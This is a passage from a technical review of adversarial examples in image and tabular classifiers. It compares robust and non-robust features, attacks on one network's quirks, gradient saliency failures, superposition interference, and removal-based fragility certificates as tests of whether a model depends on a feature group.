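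In their definitions, each pattern f is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label y is −1 or 1. A pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every input. A useful pattern that fails this condition is non-robust.

Suppose an attacker can shift a standardized column by 0.1. If the column's correlation with the label is 0.3, the average falls to 0.2, so the column is robust. If the correlation is 0.05, the average falls to −0.05, so the column points to the wrong class. That column still improves predictions on unaltered data, so ordinary training does not penalize the model for using it.

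Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks use such patterns as follows:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose another class for each training image, and change the image slightly until the network predicts that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. To a person, it now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

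The new network classified 63.3% of test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class were given the same new class. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. If the attacks had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing that works on ordinary images.

The 63.3% result for random classes is weaker evidence than the 43.7% result for a fixed rule. Suppose a robust pattern equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels are unrelated to this pattern, but the attack pushes it slightly towards whichever label the image received, and a new network can learn from that shift. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such robust patterns account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues,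 2019) explains that a fixed rule prevents this, because the robust patterns then point to the wrong class and learning them lowers the test accuracy.

The experiment shows that attacks can alter patterns that vary in ordinary images and predict their labels. It doesn't measure how much the first network depended on those patterns, because the new network could learn little else that would help on the test, while the first could also use the robust patterns. One could apply the experiment to a single group of input features by restricting the changes in step 2 to that group. If the new network still did better than chance under a fixed rule, the attack through that group must have altered something predictive.

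### Attacks on one network's quirks

Some attacks succeed without altering any predictive pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that pushed one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images against the chosen network and 0.8% against a newly trained network. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

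Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the new labels. A network trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but one trained on the new attacks managed only 2.5%. That is below chance because the network had learned the robust patterns together with their false labels. The attacked network was highly sensitive to the new changes, yet the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from them.

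Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But after a ResNet had fitted 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped nearly every test prediction. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the sensitivity came from memorizing the wrong labels.

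Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some attacks use predictive patterns, not that all do. They call the question one of "sensitivity vs reliance". Both sides therefore agree that a successful attack doesn't by itself show which kind of weakness it used.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to distinguish the two. They train four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked one but different random seeds. They then measure how far an attack moves the average prediction of these four, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, and divide the result by the average distance between predictions for ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the attack moved the average prediction about as far as replacing the image with a real one from the other class would. They call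 an attack with a value near 0, which has little effect on networks other than its target, an adversarial bug.

The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
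|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

By this measure, most successful attacks on the standard network were bugs at the smallest budget, and almost none were bugs at 8/255. This is a problem for gradient scores, because they predict attacks best at small budgets, where a successful attack is the weakest evidence that the model depends on the group.

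However, a small budget can lower the measure for another reason. If an image is close to the attacked network's decision boundary, slightly altering a predictive pattern can change that network's prediction while barely affecting the other four. Budget size probably accounts for some of the trend, but it can't account for all of it, because SAM reduced the share from 64.3% to 27.8% with the budget fixed at 1/255. The measure also relies on networks with different seeds learning the same patterns. If only the attacked network had learned a predictive pattern, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug.

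The SAM results also suggest that sensitivity can fall while the learned patterns stay much the same. SAM raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but the smallest ℓ∞ change that altered predictive patterns stayed at 0.013 on average. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. So a group's sensitivity score could drop after retraining with SAM even if the model used the group as much as before.

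### Steep gradients where there is nothing to see

Many explanation methods assume that input features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a procedure called DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score. They then made one dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

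Across four image datasets, Shah and colleagues found that standard networks can fail the DiffROAR test badly, while adversarially trained ones pass fairly consistently. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, standard fully connected networks passed whatever fraction of the pixels remained. Like other tests that involve retraining, DiffROAR doesn't check how the original network used the pixels.

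Their second test avoids this problem. Each image in BlockMNIST has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other always contains the same square with two diagonals, which has no information about the class. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the uninformative block feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks the places where digits appear in other images. They prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

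For groups of features, this failure concerns a group's role in a single image, and a gradient score can still be right about the group's role across the data. Suppose the two groups are the top and bottom halves of the image. The model depends on both, since copying in another image's top half can add or remove a digit. A steep gradient in the top half also correctly indicates that the model is sensitive to tiny changes there, even when that half contains only the square. But the gradient misidentifies which half determined the prediction for that image.

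Gradients of class scores can also be manipulated, because they include slopes that every class shares. For example, adding 50 times the standardized heart rate to the scores for both "survives" and "dies" would make heart rate dominate the gradient of either score without changing the model's predictions. Anyone who can edit the model could use this to exaggerate or hide a group's importance, and training doesn't prevent such a term from arising by itself.

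A term shared by all the logits cancels in the margin and the loss, so it does not affect their gradients. Shah and colleagues report that their DiffROAR results also hold for loss gradients, which rules out a shared term as the explanation for the failures.

### Interference between internal representations

An attack can also work through a group that the model does depend on but has no good reason to use. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace some attacks to how networks store information. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network that has to represent more than m concepts must let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then partly activates others, an unwanted effect called interference.

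A small case can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are five classes, each with one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network represents the classes in two dimensions, as directions spaced 72° apart. Each class's score is the overlap between its direction and the sum of all five directions, weighted by the inputs. The score of class 1 minus the score of class 2 is then

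0.69x₁ − 0.69x₂ − 1.12x₃ + 1.12x₅.

The inputs x₃ and x₅ have the steepest slopes, although they are irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2. An attacker who wants to replace class 1 with class 2 should start with them. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, the score difference between these classes also depends 2.6 times as much on x₃ as on x₁. In this example, we can correctly infer from high sensitivity that the score difference depends on an input, but not that the input provides useful evidence. On sparse data, where few inputs are active at once, the network may rarely make a mistake because of this dependence.

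Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on tasks of this kind and found that the directions of PGD attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer.

They then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. For CIFAR-10, they used the overlaps to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other eight classes. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the observed effects when the layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. However, the two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay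 raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so interference can also matter in networks that aren't deliberately restricted. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but they don't conclude that it is necessary.

Their results also make Crawford and colleagues' measure harder to interpret. In the artificial tasks, attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 98% of the time when strong correlations led every network to arrange its directions in the same way. An attack can therefore affect every network in an ensemble because they share the same interference. Although transfer rules out a weakness peculiar to one network, the attacked inputs may still not be evidence for the class.

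### Removing groups one after another

Removing a whole group changes the input much more than most attacks do, so it comes closer to testing whether the model depends on that group. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) removes groups to find confident predictions that rest on very few of them. Its certificates record how a prediction fails under stated conditions. Unlike the robustness certificates discussed earlier, they don't prove that a prediction is safe.

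In the tabular datasets, each original variable forms a group with all the columns derived from it. For each prediction, the method replaces one group at a time with a baseline, such as its training mean, and records the fall in margin. It then removes the groups cumulatively, starting with the one that caused the largest fall. The final score combines three measures: the average fall in margin during the cumulative removal, the number of groups removed before the prediction flips, and the smallest partial loss of information that flips it.

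Cumulative removal can find damage that requires changing two groups together, which one-step tests miss, as with the earlier margin 1 + max(a, b).

Cenacchi and colleagues tested the score on seven datasets with nine kinds of model. They counted a prediction as brittle if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.90 but separate random masking, dropout or noise flipped it or cut its margin by at least half. In a second test, they replaced fields that are sometimes missing or unknown in the original data. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random brittle prediction above a random stable one.

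| Score | Random masking, dropout and noise | Naturally unavailable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate score | 0.914 | 0.827 |
| Grouped SHAP | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| Permutation importance | 0.691 | – |
| Largest one-step fall in margin | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| Random order of removal | 0.504 | – |

The full score beat grouped SHAP by about 0.20 in the first test and 0.13 in the second. It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from progressive removal. One part of the score, the average loss of margin along the removal path, has an AUROC of 0.756 in one table and 0.590 in another, and the lower figure matches the paper's results for the separate datasets. If 0.590 is correct, this part does worse than the largest one-step fall. In a smaller experiment, the number of removals before a flip was the most informative part, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with 0.976 for the full score.

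The comparison also favours the certificate because the one-step score uses the absolute fall in margin, while brittleness is defined by the fall relative to the original margin. A prediction whose margin drops from 10 to 7 would outrank one whose margin drops from 2.5 to 0.5, even though only the second counts as brittle. Dividing the score by the original margin might have narrowed the gap.

More importantly, the test compares predictions rather than groups. Permutation importance and grouped SHAP measure the role of each group, so Cenacchi and colleagues had to convert their scores into one number per prediction. The two methods' lower AUROCs therefore don't show that they rank groups badly. The certificate is more useful to a hospital that wants to know which patients' predictions would change if a laboratory feed failed than to one that wants to know which feed the model depends on most.

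### What each score supports

| Result for a group | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A large fall in margin under attack | An attacker can exploit the group at that input and budget | Whether ordinary changes to the group matter |
| A steep margin gradient | The same, for very small budgets | Whether the effect continues over larger changes |
| A low mean squared gradient over the data | Low dependence, if the groups are independent and the features continuous | Whether a few inputs are still exploitable |
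| An attack that transfers to other seeds | The weakness comes from the data or the design more than from one network's quirks | Whether the group is useful evidence |
| A large D(G) | The model depends on the group | Whether the dependence improves accuracy, and whether small changes can exploit it |
| A large loss of accuracy when the group's values are exchanged | The model uses the group as evidence | Whether the exchange created unrealistic records |
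| A flip after removing a few groups | That prediction has narrow support | How the groups rank for the whole model |

Showing that the model depends on a group requires testing the deployed model with changes as large as those in the data. The simplest such test copies the group's values between records and needs only forward passes. The test should measure D(G) and the loss of accuracy for the group alone, for the group together with its close correlates, and for the group together with any other group that might substitute for it. Planting a shortcut makes it possible to check whether the test finds a group the model is known to depend on.

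To test whether a particular attack exploits that dependence, one can scale up its change to the group until it matches how much the group normally varies in that direction, then apply the scaled change at many ordinary inputs. In the four-feature example, scaling the attack on a from 0.01 to 1 increases the fall in margin from 0.08 to 8. For b, the fall never exceeds 0.2, however large the change. An attack that makes two identical columns differ can't be scaled this way, because the data don't vary in that direction.
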